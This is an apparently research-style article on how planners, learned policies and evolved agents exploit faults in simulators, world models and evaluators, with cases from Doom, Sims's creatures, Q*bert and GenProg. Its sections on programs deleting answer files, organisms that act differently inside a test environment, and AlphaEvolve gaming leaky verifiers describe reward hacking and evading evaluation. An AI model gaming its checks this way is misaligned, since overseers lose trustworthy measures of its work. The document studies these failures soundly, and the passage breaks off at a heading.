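# How planners, learned policies and evolved agents exploit errors in simulators and learned world models

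## What a simulator exploit is and how optimisation finds one

A simulator exploit is behaviour that scores highly in a simulator only because the simulator departs from what its makers meant it to represent. Researchers have reported such behaviour since at least the 1990s, when they evolved artificial creatures in simulated physics, and it still occurs when a computer searches for good behaviour inside an imitation of an environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a neural network to imitate a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then trained an artificial player inside the imitation and scored it by how long it stayed alive. In some early runs, the player moved in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

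Some simulators, such as physics engines, are programs that people write by hand. Others are *learned models*, or *world models*, which are networks trained on recorded experience to predict what follows an action and then used in place of the real environment. Exploiting errors in a learned model is usually called *model exploitation*.

### States, rewards and the transfer gap

A maze is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The *state* is whatever about the present situation bears on what happens next, here the cell in which the agent stands. An *action* is a move in some direction. The *transition model* gives the next state for each state and action, or the probabilities of several next states. After each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, and the *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later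 rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter, so 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This is the *planning horizon* of an optimiser that discounts. For a program that plans a fixed number of moves ahead, the horizon is the number of moves. The *value* of a policy is its average return.

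Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, draw a maze in which a faulty learned model lets the agent clip through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps, while the legitimate route takes 7. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In the model, the shortcut returns 0.9² = 0.81 and the legitimate route returns 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. In the real maze, the wall blocks the shortcut, so it returns 0. The *transfer gap* is a behaviour's score in the model minus its score in the real environment. It is 0.81 for the shortcut and 0 for the legitimate route.

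An optimiser compares behaviours only by their simulated scores, and cannot separate the real score from the transfer gap that the simulator adds to it. The search therefore favours behaviours that the model overrates and discards, unnoticed, those it underrates. This can happen even when the model is accurate overall. Bhamidipaty and his co-authors pretrained maze models on 500 recorded moves per network, and these predicted between 84 and 88 per cent of moves correctly, but a single missing wall in the right place is enough to create an exploit. Learned models also tend to make errors where they have little training data. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, when a policy does well in the model but fails outside it, the usual reason is that it visits states far from anything in the training data.

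### Planners, learned policies and evolutionary search

The cases involve three kinds of optimiser, which differ in how much information they need about individual steps. They also differ in *optimisation budget*, the number of candidate plans or policies they try or the number of optimisation steps they take.

A *planner* searches over action sequences in a model and carries out the best one it finds. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti, 2020) describes the standard loop. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, runs each one through the model from the current state and adds up the predicted rewards. It shifts the random draw towards the best few sequences, draws again, and repeats this for several rounds. Then it carries out only the first action of the plan, observes the new state and starts over. In the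 paper's toy problem, the planner drew 20 sequences a round for ten rounds and kept the best four each time. PETS, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), runs the same loop but follows several simulated copies of the state through each sequence and averages their rewards. It also adds every real step to the model's training data.

This search method, the cross-entropy method, uses only the total for each sequence. A planner can instead compute how the total would change if each action changed slightly, and adjust all the actions accordingly. This helps when there are many actions, but such a planner gets stuck more easily on a mediocre plan. Neither method checks whether a predicted step could really happen, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues count the planner's exploitation of model errors among the main causes of poor plans.

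Replanning after every step offers some protection, because each new plan starts from the real state. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a gradient-based planner on a task in which a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright. The differences were small across three training seeds, with ten episodes each. The paper's tentative explanation is that the horizon was probably short enough and that replanning may have helped. The comparison covers only one task, but the planner showed no sign of exploiting its imperfect model.

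Reinforcement learning of a policy searches in advance and produces a network that can act without a model. In policy-gradient methods, the policy chooses actions with some randomness, and training raises the probability of actions that went with a high return. This requires the probability of the chosen action at every step. As Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the variance of the gradient estimate therefore grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode. To reduce it, practitioners discount later rewards or train a second network to estimate the return still to come from each state. Either remedy can bias the result, and discounting does so when an action has long-lasting effects. This bias affects exploits whose reward arrives late. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward that arrives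 20 steps after the action that made it possible counts for 12 per cent of its full value, and with γ at 0.99 it counts for 82 per cent.

Evolutionary search varies a policy's parameters rather than its individual actions. An *evolution strategy* makes many copies of a policy, adds random noise to each copy's parameters, runs every copy for a whole episode, and moves the original towards the copies that scored best. It uses only each episode's total score, without discounting, so a reward on the last step counts as much as a reward on the first. The copies can run in parallel, which makes it easy to run many episodes. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 parallel workers to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. Their humanoids also learned to walk sideways or backwards, which never happened with the policy-gradient method they used for comparison. Ha and Schmidhuber also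 trained their Doom player by evolutionary search, over only 1,088 parameters.

A drawback of scoring whole episodes is that the search advances only when some noisy copy scores higher than the others. A long chain of preparatory moves therefore has no effect on the search until one copy happens to complete the chain and collect the reward within a single episode. After that, the preparatory moves share the credit, because the method doesn't distinguish them from the move that earned the reward.

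### Faults in the transitions and faults in the reward

Not every unwelcome high score is a simulator exploit. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, at first scoring them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts, that he had hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to keep up their speed. The simulated physics was not at fault, since a real tower would also fall over. The flaw was in the score, and the fix was to give each creature time to settle before the measurement began.

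This is a *reward fault*, meaning that the score measures the wrong thing. In a *transition fault*, an action in the simulator leads to a state it would not lead to in reality, as with the missing wall and the vanishing fireballs. The test is whether the same behaviour would still score well in a perfect simulator with the same scoring rule. The falling tower would keep its score, but the player who puts out fireballs would lose his, so only the second is a simulator exploit. Many learned models predict the reward as well as the next state. If the designer chose a sensible reward and the network predicts it wrongly, the simulator is at fault, and behaviour that profits from the mistake is also a simulator exploit.

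The distinction matters for anyone trying to repair the trouble. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that a person who sees the two maze runs side by side, and has to say which is better at the task, may well choose the one that goes through the wall. Feedback of that sort strengthens the exploit. Ask the same person which run is more physically realistic and the answer may flip. (This part is an argument rather than a finding. When they tested whether such judgements can teach a model its physics, a program that knew the true transitions did the judging.)

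Some cases are hard to classify as either reward errors or physics errors. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using his physicist collaborators' energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. Because the score was itself a piece of simulated physics, whether to call this a reward error or a physics error seems to me more a question of wording than of fact.

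### Three forms of exploit

Optimisers find transition faults in different ways, the simplest being a single extreme action. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brakes an aircraft as it lands on a carrier, and almost at once he had near-perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. The evolved controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and so a perfect score. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board the same year, one evolved program opened with a move an enormous distance away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to enlarge their boards to include the move, and crashed. Here the extreme action exploited a fault in the rival programs rather than in a simulator.

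Other exploits depend on many small errors adding up. When Sims evolved swimmers, his simulator at first used Euler's method, which advances the world in short time steps and treats rates of change as constant within each step. The resulting error is negligible for ordinary motion but accumulates when motion is fast. Some creatures gained energy from nowhere by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies, though each twitch added almost nothing.

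The remaining form involves *setup steps*, actions that gain nothing themselves but lead to a state where a later action exploits the fault. Suppose the maze model is wrong about only one wall, in a far corner. The model correctly predicts each move towards that corner, and the move that exploits the fault is an ordinary step forward at that wall. An exploit that depends on a sequence of actions, and that no single action can carry out from an ordinary state, is a *multi-step exploit*. Exploits that accumulate small errors are also multi-step exploits.

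Later sections group the cases by these three forms, which place different demands on the optimiser. Finding an extreme action requires a search over a wide range of actions but hardly any lookahead. Twitching earns a little reward each time, so a short-sighted optimiser could in principle arrive at it gradually. Setup steps take time and earn no reward until the end, so a planner whose horizon stops before that reward has no basis for choosing them.

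### Exploitability as a reversed ranking

A model can get every score wrong and do no harm, provided it puts the candidate behaviours in the right order. Logan Bhamidipaty and co-workers at Edinburgh and Stanford built a definition on this in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Two transition models A and B are *exploitable*, for a given task and a given set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With J for the value of a policy, there are policies π and π′ such that

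J_A(π) > J_A(π′) and J_B(π′) > J_B(π).

One of the paper's proofs uses a small example with two states and two actions. The live state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the dead state gives no reward and has no exit. The actions are left and right. In model A, left is safe and right leads to the dead state with probability 0.1. In model B, the two actions are swapped. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a policy that always takes the safe action has an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a policy that always takes the risky one has an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), about 5.3.

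| Policy | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 5.3 |
| Always right | 5.3 | 10 |

Let A be the learned model and B the real world. An optimiser that works in A chooses left, which yields 10 in A but only 5.3 in B, where another choice would have yielded 10. No probability in A is off by more than 0.1 at any single step.

The definition follows the one Joar Skalse and co-workers gave for reward hacking in 2022, in which the world stays fixed and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking, because for any exploitable pair of transition models one can keep the first model and construct a second reward function that reverses the order of the same two policies. Some cases of reward hacking, however, have no counterpart in model exploitation. If the reward depends only on the action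 and the policies ignore the state, transitions don't affect the return, so two reward functions can rank the policies in opposite orders even though no error in the transitions could.

As a yes-or-no test, the definition is very strict. The paper proves that if the set of policies allows small adjustments in every direction, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result also holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best, so the reversals are not confined to bad policies that no optimiser would end up with. The proof shows that a reversed pair exists, but not whether a particular search will encounter one.

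The paper therefore adds a graded version, which counts a reversal only if the difference in value exceeds a tolerance ε under both models, and derives from it a planning horizon within which no such reversal can occur. The graded version also shows that a model with smaller errors can permit larger reversals. In a three-state example with a discount factor γ of 0.9, one faulty model's transition probabilities differed from the true ones by up to 0.81, and the pair remained exploitable up to a tolerance of 0.66. Another model's differed by up to 0.64, but that pair remained exploitable up to a tolerance of 4.35.

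## Evolved creatures that exploited physics errors

Besides the integration error that rewarded twitching swimmers, Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 exploited a second fault in their simulated physics, which shot some jumpers into the air when they struck their own corners together. Both stories, and most of the cases below, come from Lehman and colleagues, who sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes. They describe these as a "greatest hits" selection, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The anecdotes show that exploits occur, and often how they work, but can't be used to estimate how frequent they are.

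### How Sims evolved his creatures

Each creature consisted of rigid blocks, with a small neural network that drove the joints between them. Sims encoded body and network together in a graph. Each node specified one block's size, the kind of joint that attached it, and the part of the network that controlled it. A node could connect back to itself, so one description could produce a tail of similar segments. The network received signals about joint angles, contact and light. Some of its units were oscillators, which produce a steady wave without any input. Sims capped the force at each joint in proportion to the cross-section of the parts it connected.

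A generation typically had 300 creatures. Sims ran each one in the simulated world, kept the best-scoring fifth, and refilled the population with altered copies of the survivors and crosses between them. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, so it tested at most about 30,000 creatures. A swimmer's score was its average speed, with extra weight on its speed late in the test so that steady swimming would beat a single push at the start.

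### Why twitching paid

The simplest stand-in for a twitching limb is a weight on a spring. Let x be its distance from rest, v its velocity and ω its frequency in radians per second, so that the spring's pull gives it an acceleration of −ω²x. Euler's method computes the state one time step dt later as

x_new = x + v·dt
v_new = v − ω²x·dt

The energy, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Put the new values into this formula, and the terms containing x times v cancel, which leaves

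E_new = E × (1 + ω²dt²).

A frictionless spring keeps its energy, so the factor by which its energy changes at each time step should be exactly 1. Under Euler's method, the factor is always greater than 1, wherever the limb is in its swing. When position and velocity are plotted with the right scaling, the true motion follows a circle whose radius represents the energy. Euler's method steps along the tangent to this circle, so each step ends outside it, at a higher energy.

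The gain depends on the square of the frequency. Suppose that the time step is a hundredth of a second.

| Swings per second | ω·dt | Energy added per step | Energy after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.01 times the start |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 1% | 2.7 times |
| 8 | 0.5 | 25% | 4.9 billion times |

In water, drag takes energy out of the limb. If drag slows it at a rate c, its energy is multiplied by an average of 1 − c·dt + ω²dt² per step, so the limb gains energy only when ω²dt is greater than c. With c at 0.5 per second and the same time step, the threshold is a little above one swing per second. A limb swinging slower than this loses energy, as a real one would, though a little too slowly, while a faster limb gains energy. This fits the finding that only fast motion caused trouble.

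Sims's rule that joint strength is proportional to cross-section may explain why the twitching parts were small. Halving every dimension of a part quarters its cross-section and cuts its mass to an eighth, so the joint has twice as much force per unit of mass and can reverse the part's direction more quickly.

The search had an easy path to this behaviour. One oscillator connected to one joint is enough to make a limb twitch, and small mutations could speed it up. Past the threshold, every increase in frequency brought more free energy and a higher score, and the extra weight on late speed favoured a gain that grows with time. No joint exceeded its permitted force at any moment. At 1.6 swings per second, each simulated state was also within one per cent of the correct energy, given the state before it. (The spring is only a stand-in, since the anecdote gives neither the step length nor the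 twitching frequency.)

Sims's published simulator instead used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which samples the forces several times within each step and adjusts the step length based on an estimate of the error. At ω·dt = 0.1, Euler's method increases the spring's energy by one part in a hundred at each step, while the classical fourth-order method changes it by one part in 72 million.

### Corners that launched the jumpers

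The jumpers exploited an error in the code for detecting and responding to collisions. When two parts of the same body touched at their corners in a certain way, the simulator threw the whole creature upwards.

Here the gain comes in one burst. The creature first has to fold its body until the corners meet at the right angle, and these setup steps, which probably took a fraction of a second, add nothing to its score. Evolution could also shorten the sequence by changing the body, because once a mutation had put a corner in the right place, much cruder flapping would make it strike. One of the scores Sims used for jumping was the greatest height that the creature's lowest part reached during the test, so a single lucky contact is enough for a high score.

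In another case the simulated physics mishandled the conservation of momentum, and creatures grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them. Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* has a video with outtakes of this sort of cheating. After he patched the faults, the creatures eventually evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the physics. He concluded that evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, even rounding errors, and that this is an amusing way to debug a simulator but not the most practical one.

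### Soft robots whose bodies were the setup

Two decades later, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved robots made of small soft cubes. Each cube was soft tissue, stiff tissue or one of two kinds of muscle. The muscles changed size by 20 per cent in a fixed rhythm, one kind swelling while the other shrank. The robots had no sensors or neural network, so their behaviour depended entirely on the type and position of their cubes. Each robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. Each run evolved a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations, a similar number of evaluations to Sims's longer runs.

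Lehman and colleagues describe simulated robots that evolved to exploit the simulator's time step. To save computing time, the simulator used a rule of thumb that assumed bodies with more cells were less stable and gave them smaller time steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Within one such step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, adding energy that had no physical source, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

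The error depends strongly on the length of the time step. A cell falling at speed u moves u·dt in one step, so it can end up to that far below the surface without having slowed down. If the floor acts as a spring of stiffness k, a cell at depth d has ½kd² of stored energy that was not taken from its motion. A step ten times as long allows ten times the depth and a hundred times the energy. How much of this energy the robot keeps depends on how the next few steps happen to fall, but a few bodies that keep some are enough for selection to act on.

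The robot does not choose its actions, so the exploit does not show up in them. Its muscles contract in the same rhythm as a legitimate crawler's, and the decisive step, removing cells, happens before the test starts. A planner that could not change the robot's body would never encounter this fault unless it was given a tiny robot to control.

The anecdote does not quite match the published description of the simulator. In *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, Hiller and Lipson (2012) calculate the longest safe time step as dt < 1/(2πω_max), where ω_max is the largest value of √(k/m) for any bond between neighbouring cells, k is the bond's stiffness and m is the mass it moves. The number of cells does not enter the formula, so either the robot experiments added their own rule or the anecdote is simplified. The 2012 description does include the weakness at the floor. A very stiff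 floor would have forced a shorter time step on the whole simulation, so Hiller and Lipson made the floor only as stiff as the cell touching it and accepted that cells would sometimes sink in significantly.

Sims's twitchers would also have done poorly in their simulator. It updates each cell's momentum first and then moves the cell using the new momentum, whereas the plain Euler method uses the old one. For the weight on a spring, this change keeps the energy bounded as long as ω·dt stays below 2. The simulator also damps the relative motion of neighbouring cells, partly to stop numerical errors from accumulating. The robots got their free energy through the ground, which these protections did not cover.

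The repair increased damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of the robots, and changed the calculation of the time step to reduce penetration. The results became more realistic, and Lehman and colleagues describe robots from the same system that crawled like inchworms.

Choosing a time step remains a compromise in later simulators. *Materials Matter* (2024), a study of simulated hopping robots, tested 400 combinations of density and stiffness, shortening the step for each until the simulation ran without errors. Soft plastics needed a step of 0.001 seconds, while aluminium and steel needed 0.0001 seconds. A search that can change the material can therefore produce a design for which a fixed step is too long.

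### Robots that climbed walls

NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives (NERO) is a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve during play. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the game's ready-made engine, and carried them straight up the walls. After the developers closed this loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

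Lehman and colleagues do not explain the bug, so it is unclear whether each wiggle raised the robot slightly or whether the robot had to complete a particular pattern first. In either case, the exploit was a movement rather than a single abnormal command, and its repeated appearance suggests that the search reached it easily.

### Faults that one extreme output triggers

In Robert Feldt's aircraft brake simulation, one sufficiently large command made the stored force roll over to zero. For example, a 16-bit counter can hold numbers up to 65,535, and adding 1 to that gives 0. The anecdote's heading describes a floating-point overflow, but numbers in the usual floating-point format become infinity when they grow too large, so the rollover probably happened in an integer. Because a single command triggers the fault, the search could find it almost immediately.

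Lehman and colleagues credit this episode with starting a line of research on using evolution to test software. Feldt (1998) evolved eighty controllers for an aircraft-braking system and ran them on 10,000 test cases to see whether separately evolved programs fail on different cases. To some degree, they did. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) proposed evolving programs early in a project to learn which inputs are difficult and what effects different requirements would have.

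The program that won at five-in-a-row with an enormously distant move could play so far away because its output units passed their signal through an exponential function. Raising the signal by 1 multiplied the coordinate by about 2.7, and a signal of 20 gave a coordinate of about 485 million. An opponent that stored the whole board as a rectangle would have needed a trillion cells to include a move only a million squares away in each direction. The network only had to produce a large number on its first turn, and random mutation can create a network that does so.

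In William Punch's carbon search, each candidate was a complete arrangement of atoms, with no actions involved. The physicists described their energy model as well tested, but it had presumably been tested on arrangements that occur in nature, and a formula that fits ordinary distances between atoms may not give a sensible value at distance zero. They patched the model so that atoms could no longer share a point. The search then found new low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

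All of these faults involved inputs at the edge of what the program's author had imagined. A simple limit on the braking command or the coordinate would have removed the exploit. The carbon case is less reassuring, because the patch there was such a limit and it left the model with another fault of the same kind.

### Noise as a general repair

Patches remove one fault at a time, and only after somebody has noticed it, but random noise in the simulation can make whole families of exploits unreliable even if nobody has noticed them. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this idea on the Khepera, a real two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors.

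They measured how the robot's sensors and motors responded, fitted a mathematical model to the measurements, evolved neural controllers in the resulting simulation and loaded them onto the robot. For each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp, they made five runs without noise, five with noise at the measured level and five with twice that much. They then scored each controller out of ten for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. The average scores were as follows.

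| Noise in the simulation | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One controller evolved in a noise-free simulation got round the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. It scored well because the simulated robot always responded identically in the same situation. The real robot's turns were never quite ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit, and because its network ignored the sensors on one side, it ran into things. No single turn was unusual, but the controller relied on every turn being the same, and even a little noise in the simulation would have lowered its score.

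Too much noise also created an exploit. A light seeker from a double-noise run had two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, the light reaching both sensors was just below the threshold for a reading. In the simulation, the exaggerated noise occasionally pushed both sensors over the threshold together, and the robot moved forward. This rarely happened on the real robot, which jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It scored 2 for correspondence, the lowest of all thirty.

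Jakobi and colleagues gave the scores themselves, and with five runs in each group the averages are rough. They also chose a robot that is easier to simulate than most. But their experiment provides a count of successes as well as failures, which the anecdotes cannot. They never saw a controller behave completely differently in reality than in simulation. They had also hoped that surplus noise would blur the errors in their model, but they call their evidence for this inconclusive. Ha and Schmidhuber later used noise for a similar purpose in their learned model of Doom.

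### Programs that exploited their evaluators

Evolved computer programs exploit flaws in automatic tests in the same way. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to a program and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. When another test limited processor time, it produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

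Another experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files. That program and the others in its generation then received perfect scores, though the others had done nothing unusual. Someone who inspected only the later high scorers would have found broken programs but no sign of the cause. In all these cases, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

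Charles Ofria's experiment came closer to a simulator exploit, because his test was supposed to represent another environment. He wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

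Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Some programs evolved to perform the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and the survivors could copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the real environment, and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

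Evolutionary search now often uses a language model to write the variations. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as a combination of Gemini models, automated evaluators and evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve has been used for data-centre scheduling, chip circuits and open problems in mathematics. A model that can read and write code proposes its mutations, but selection still depends on a score.

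*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to mathematical problems, reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One source was "leaky" verifiers, which checked only separate points when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. Another was evaluators that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

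As an example of a leak of the first kind, suppose that a function on the interval from 0 to 1 must never be negative, and the verifier tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function 0.1 − sin²(10πx) passes because it equals 0.1 at each of these points, but it falls to −0.9 halfway between them. The soft robots' simulator had the same defect. It checked for contact with the floor only at the end of each time step, and cells passed through the floor in between. A finer grid only narrows the gaps between tests, while bounding the function over each whole interval removes them.

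Much of the human work therefore goes into the verifier. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes one such harness for a geometric problem, in which the evolving program proposes the centres of circles and a fixed checker computes the radius. The checker rejects malformed output and can subtract a small penalty for numerical instability. Under the paper's approach, mathematicians design a score that reflects the intended mathematics and treat whatever the search returns as a conjecture until someone proves it.

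## Console games: Q*bert, Super Mario Bros. and Montezuma's Revenge

In 2018 an evolution strategy found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that let it score close to a million points in a single episode. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match the more elaborate one that Salimans and colleagues had used, by training both on eight Atari games. The games ran in an *emulator*, a program that imitates a console's hardware so that the original game code runs on a modern computer. The rules came from that code, so the researchers did not have to write them, as Sims had written his physics, or train a network to learn them. Any bug that an agent found was either in the original game or in the emulator, and only a bug in the original game also works on a real console.

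### The evolution strategy step by step

The policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters. Its input was four recent screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and it always chose the joystick move with the highest output. The emulator held that move for four frames before the network chose again. Training began with random parameters and repeated four steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the current parameters and add different random noise to each.
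2. Let each copy play one episode and record its total score.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the noise of the best 50.
4. Add a weighted average of that noise to the current parameters.

If θ stands for the parameters, σ for the size of the noise and εᵢ for the noise of the copy in place i, the update is

θ_new = θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀).

The weight wᵢ is proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i). The best copy therefore gets about 8 per cent of the total weight, the tenth 3.4 per cent and the fiftieth 0.02 per cent.

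The formula has no term for individual moves, so the strategy's planning horizon is the whole episode. If a copy wins because an early hop helps it a thousand moves later, the strategy keeps a share of that copy's noise, which makes it tend towards everything the copy did.

The update depends only on how the copies rank, so a copy that wins by a million points gets the same weight as one that wins by ten. If a single copy finds a bug, the update includes only about 8 per cent of its noise, which may be too little for the next 798 copies to find the bug again. An exploit probably persists only when several copies in a generation find it.

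Chrabaszcz and his co-authors ran the strategy three times on each game, using 400 processors for ten hours. They labelled this "5 hours" because 800 processors would have taken half the time. They also saved each policy after the equivalent of one hour, or after a billion frames if that came sooner. A thousand updates would take about 800,000 episodes. Each episode could last up to 25,000 moves, or nearly 28 minutes of play.

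Even with this much search, most runs on Seaquest, a submarine game, converged on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right. These policies never learned to deal with the submarine's oxygen supply, which soon ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an easily reached local optimum, because it scores much better than random play and small changes to the parameters rarely improve it.

### Blinking platforms

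In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. One of the trained agents completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the cubes started to blink and the agent's score climbed to nearly a million before the episode reached its time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. In the conference version of their paper, they add that the agent has to complete the first level in a specific sequence.

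This multi-step exploit consists entirely of ordinary joystick moves, many of them setup. Unlike the walk to a faulty wall in a maze, most of this setup earns points, because players normally score by changing the cubes' colours. The search could therefore complete the first level by improving at the intended game. It then had to find an order of moves that triggered the bug, and the strategy's random variation between copies supplied many orders to try.

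The table gives the Q*bert scores of both strategies. Each figure is the average of 30 test episodes with the finished policy.

| Strategy and training time | Highest run | Middle run | Lowest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s strategy, 1 hour | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
| 1970s strategy, 5 hours | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| Salimans and colleagues' strategy, 1 hour | 8,275 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
| Salimans and colleagues' strategy, 5 hours | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

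The average score of 263,242 has a standard deviation of 433,050 because the policy triggered the bug only some of the time. In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that 22 of the 30 test episodes gave a low score. Eight episodes of 980,000 points and 22 of 2,500 would produce almost exactly the published average and standard deviation, so probably no episode scored anywhere near 263,242.

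The test episodes differed only in how many steps, up to 30, the agent had to wait at the start. This delay made no difference for most of the other Q*bert policies. The three policies saved after one hour each got the same score in all 30 episodes. The bug seems to depend on timing that a short delay can disrupt, perhaps by changing how the enemies move.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues sorted the three runs in the table by score separately at each time, so the run that averaged 8,000 points after one hour of training may not be the one that averaged 263,242 after five. The run that found the bug could have had any of the three one-hour scores, so its average rose by a factor of between 33 and 45. The sorting also hides a decline in at least one run, since the lowest average after five hours was 5,137 and every run had averaged at least 5,850 after one hour.

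The bug turned up in only one of the three five-hour runs in the table, and in none of the three runs that used the strategy of Salimans and colleagues. One success in six runs is weak evidence about which strategy is better at finding such bugs, though more training clearly gave the successful run more chances.

### Luring an enemy off the edge

The same paper describes another Q*bert strategy, in which the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy, a purple spring, was right next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, and the agent scored points for the kill and repeated the strategy.

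The two versions of the paper explain this loop differently. According to the preprint, the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to gain an extra one. On that account, the agent was playing within the rules. The conference version says that the game, for unknown reasons, does not count the jump as a lost life, and that this was already a known bug. The agent could therefore repeat the loop indefinitely.

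Chrabaszcz and colleagues deliberately let episodes continue after the agent's first death so that it could learn strategies spanning several lives. If each jump cost a life, this choice was essential to learning the loop. Had the episode ended at the first death, a jump would have earned one kill and forfeited all later points, so copies that jumped would have ranked below copies that kept playing. The choice looks less decisive in the conference version, because the jump might never have triggered a rule that ended the episode when the life counter fell. Either way, scoring the whole episode rewards the loop in full, since each round adds to the same total.

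The agent also stopped trying to finish levels in Alien, a game that was working as intended. It picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and killed them for points. But the policy could not detect when the invincibility ran out, so it could not time its exit.

### What a faithful emulator changes

Chrabaszcz and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper that somebody has since reproduced the blinking platforms on an original Atari console. The bug is therefore in the game, not the emulator, and the same moves with the same timing score the same points on the console as in emulation. By contrast, the fireball trick in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned copy of Doom does not work in the real game.

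A behaviour exploits a simulator if it scores well there but would not in a perfect simulator. By this test, using the Q*bert bug is not a simulator exploit if the emulator is supposed to represent the console, but it is one if the game program is supposed to represent the rules its designers had in mind. This distinction matters less for the study of optimisers, because the evolution strategy had no information about where the bug came from and would have searched in the same way if the emulator had been at fault. Q*bert is good evidence that a search over whole episodes can find a multi-step exploit, but it is not evidence of how much of a simulated score would carry over to reality.

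The console test shows that the bug also occurs on a console, but not that the trained network can trigger it there. The policy triggered the bug in only eight of 30 emulated episodes and would presumably be no more reliable on a console.

A network trained to simulate Q*bert from recordings of people playing it would probably not have this bug, since hardly any recordings would show it, but it would have errors of its own. An emulator reproduces every quirk of the original program, including those nobody has seen yet, so it is useful for finding bugs in the game but is a poor example of a faulty simulator.

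### A planner that plays Super Mario Bros.

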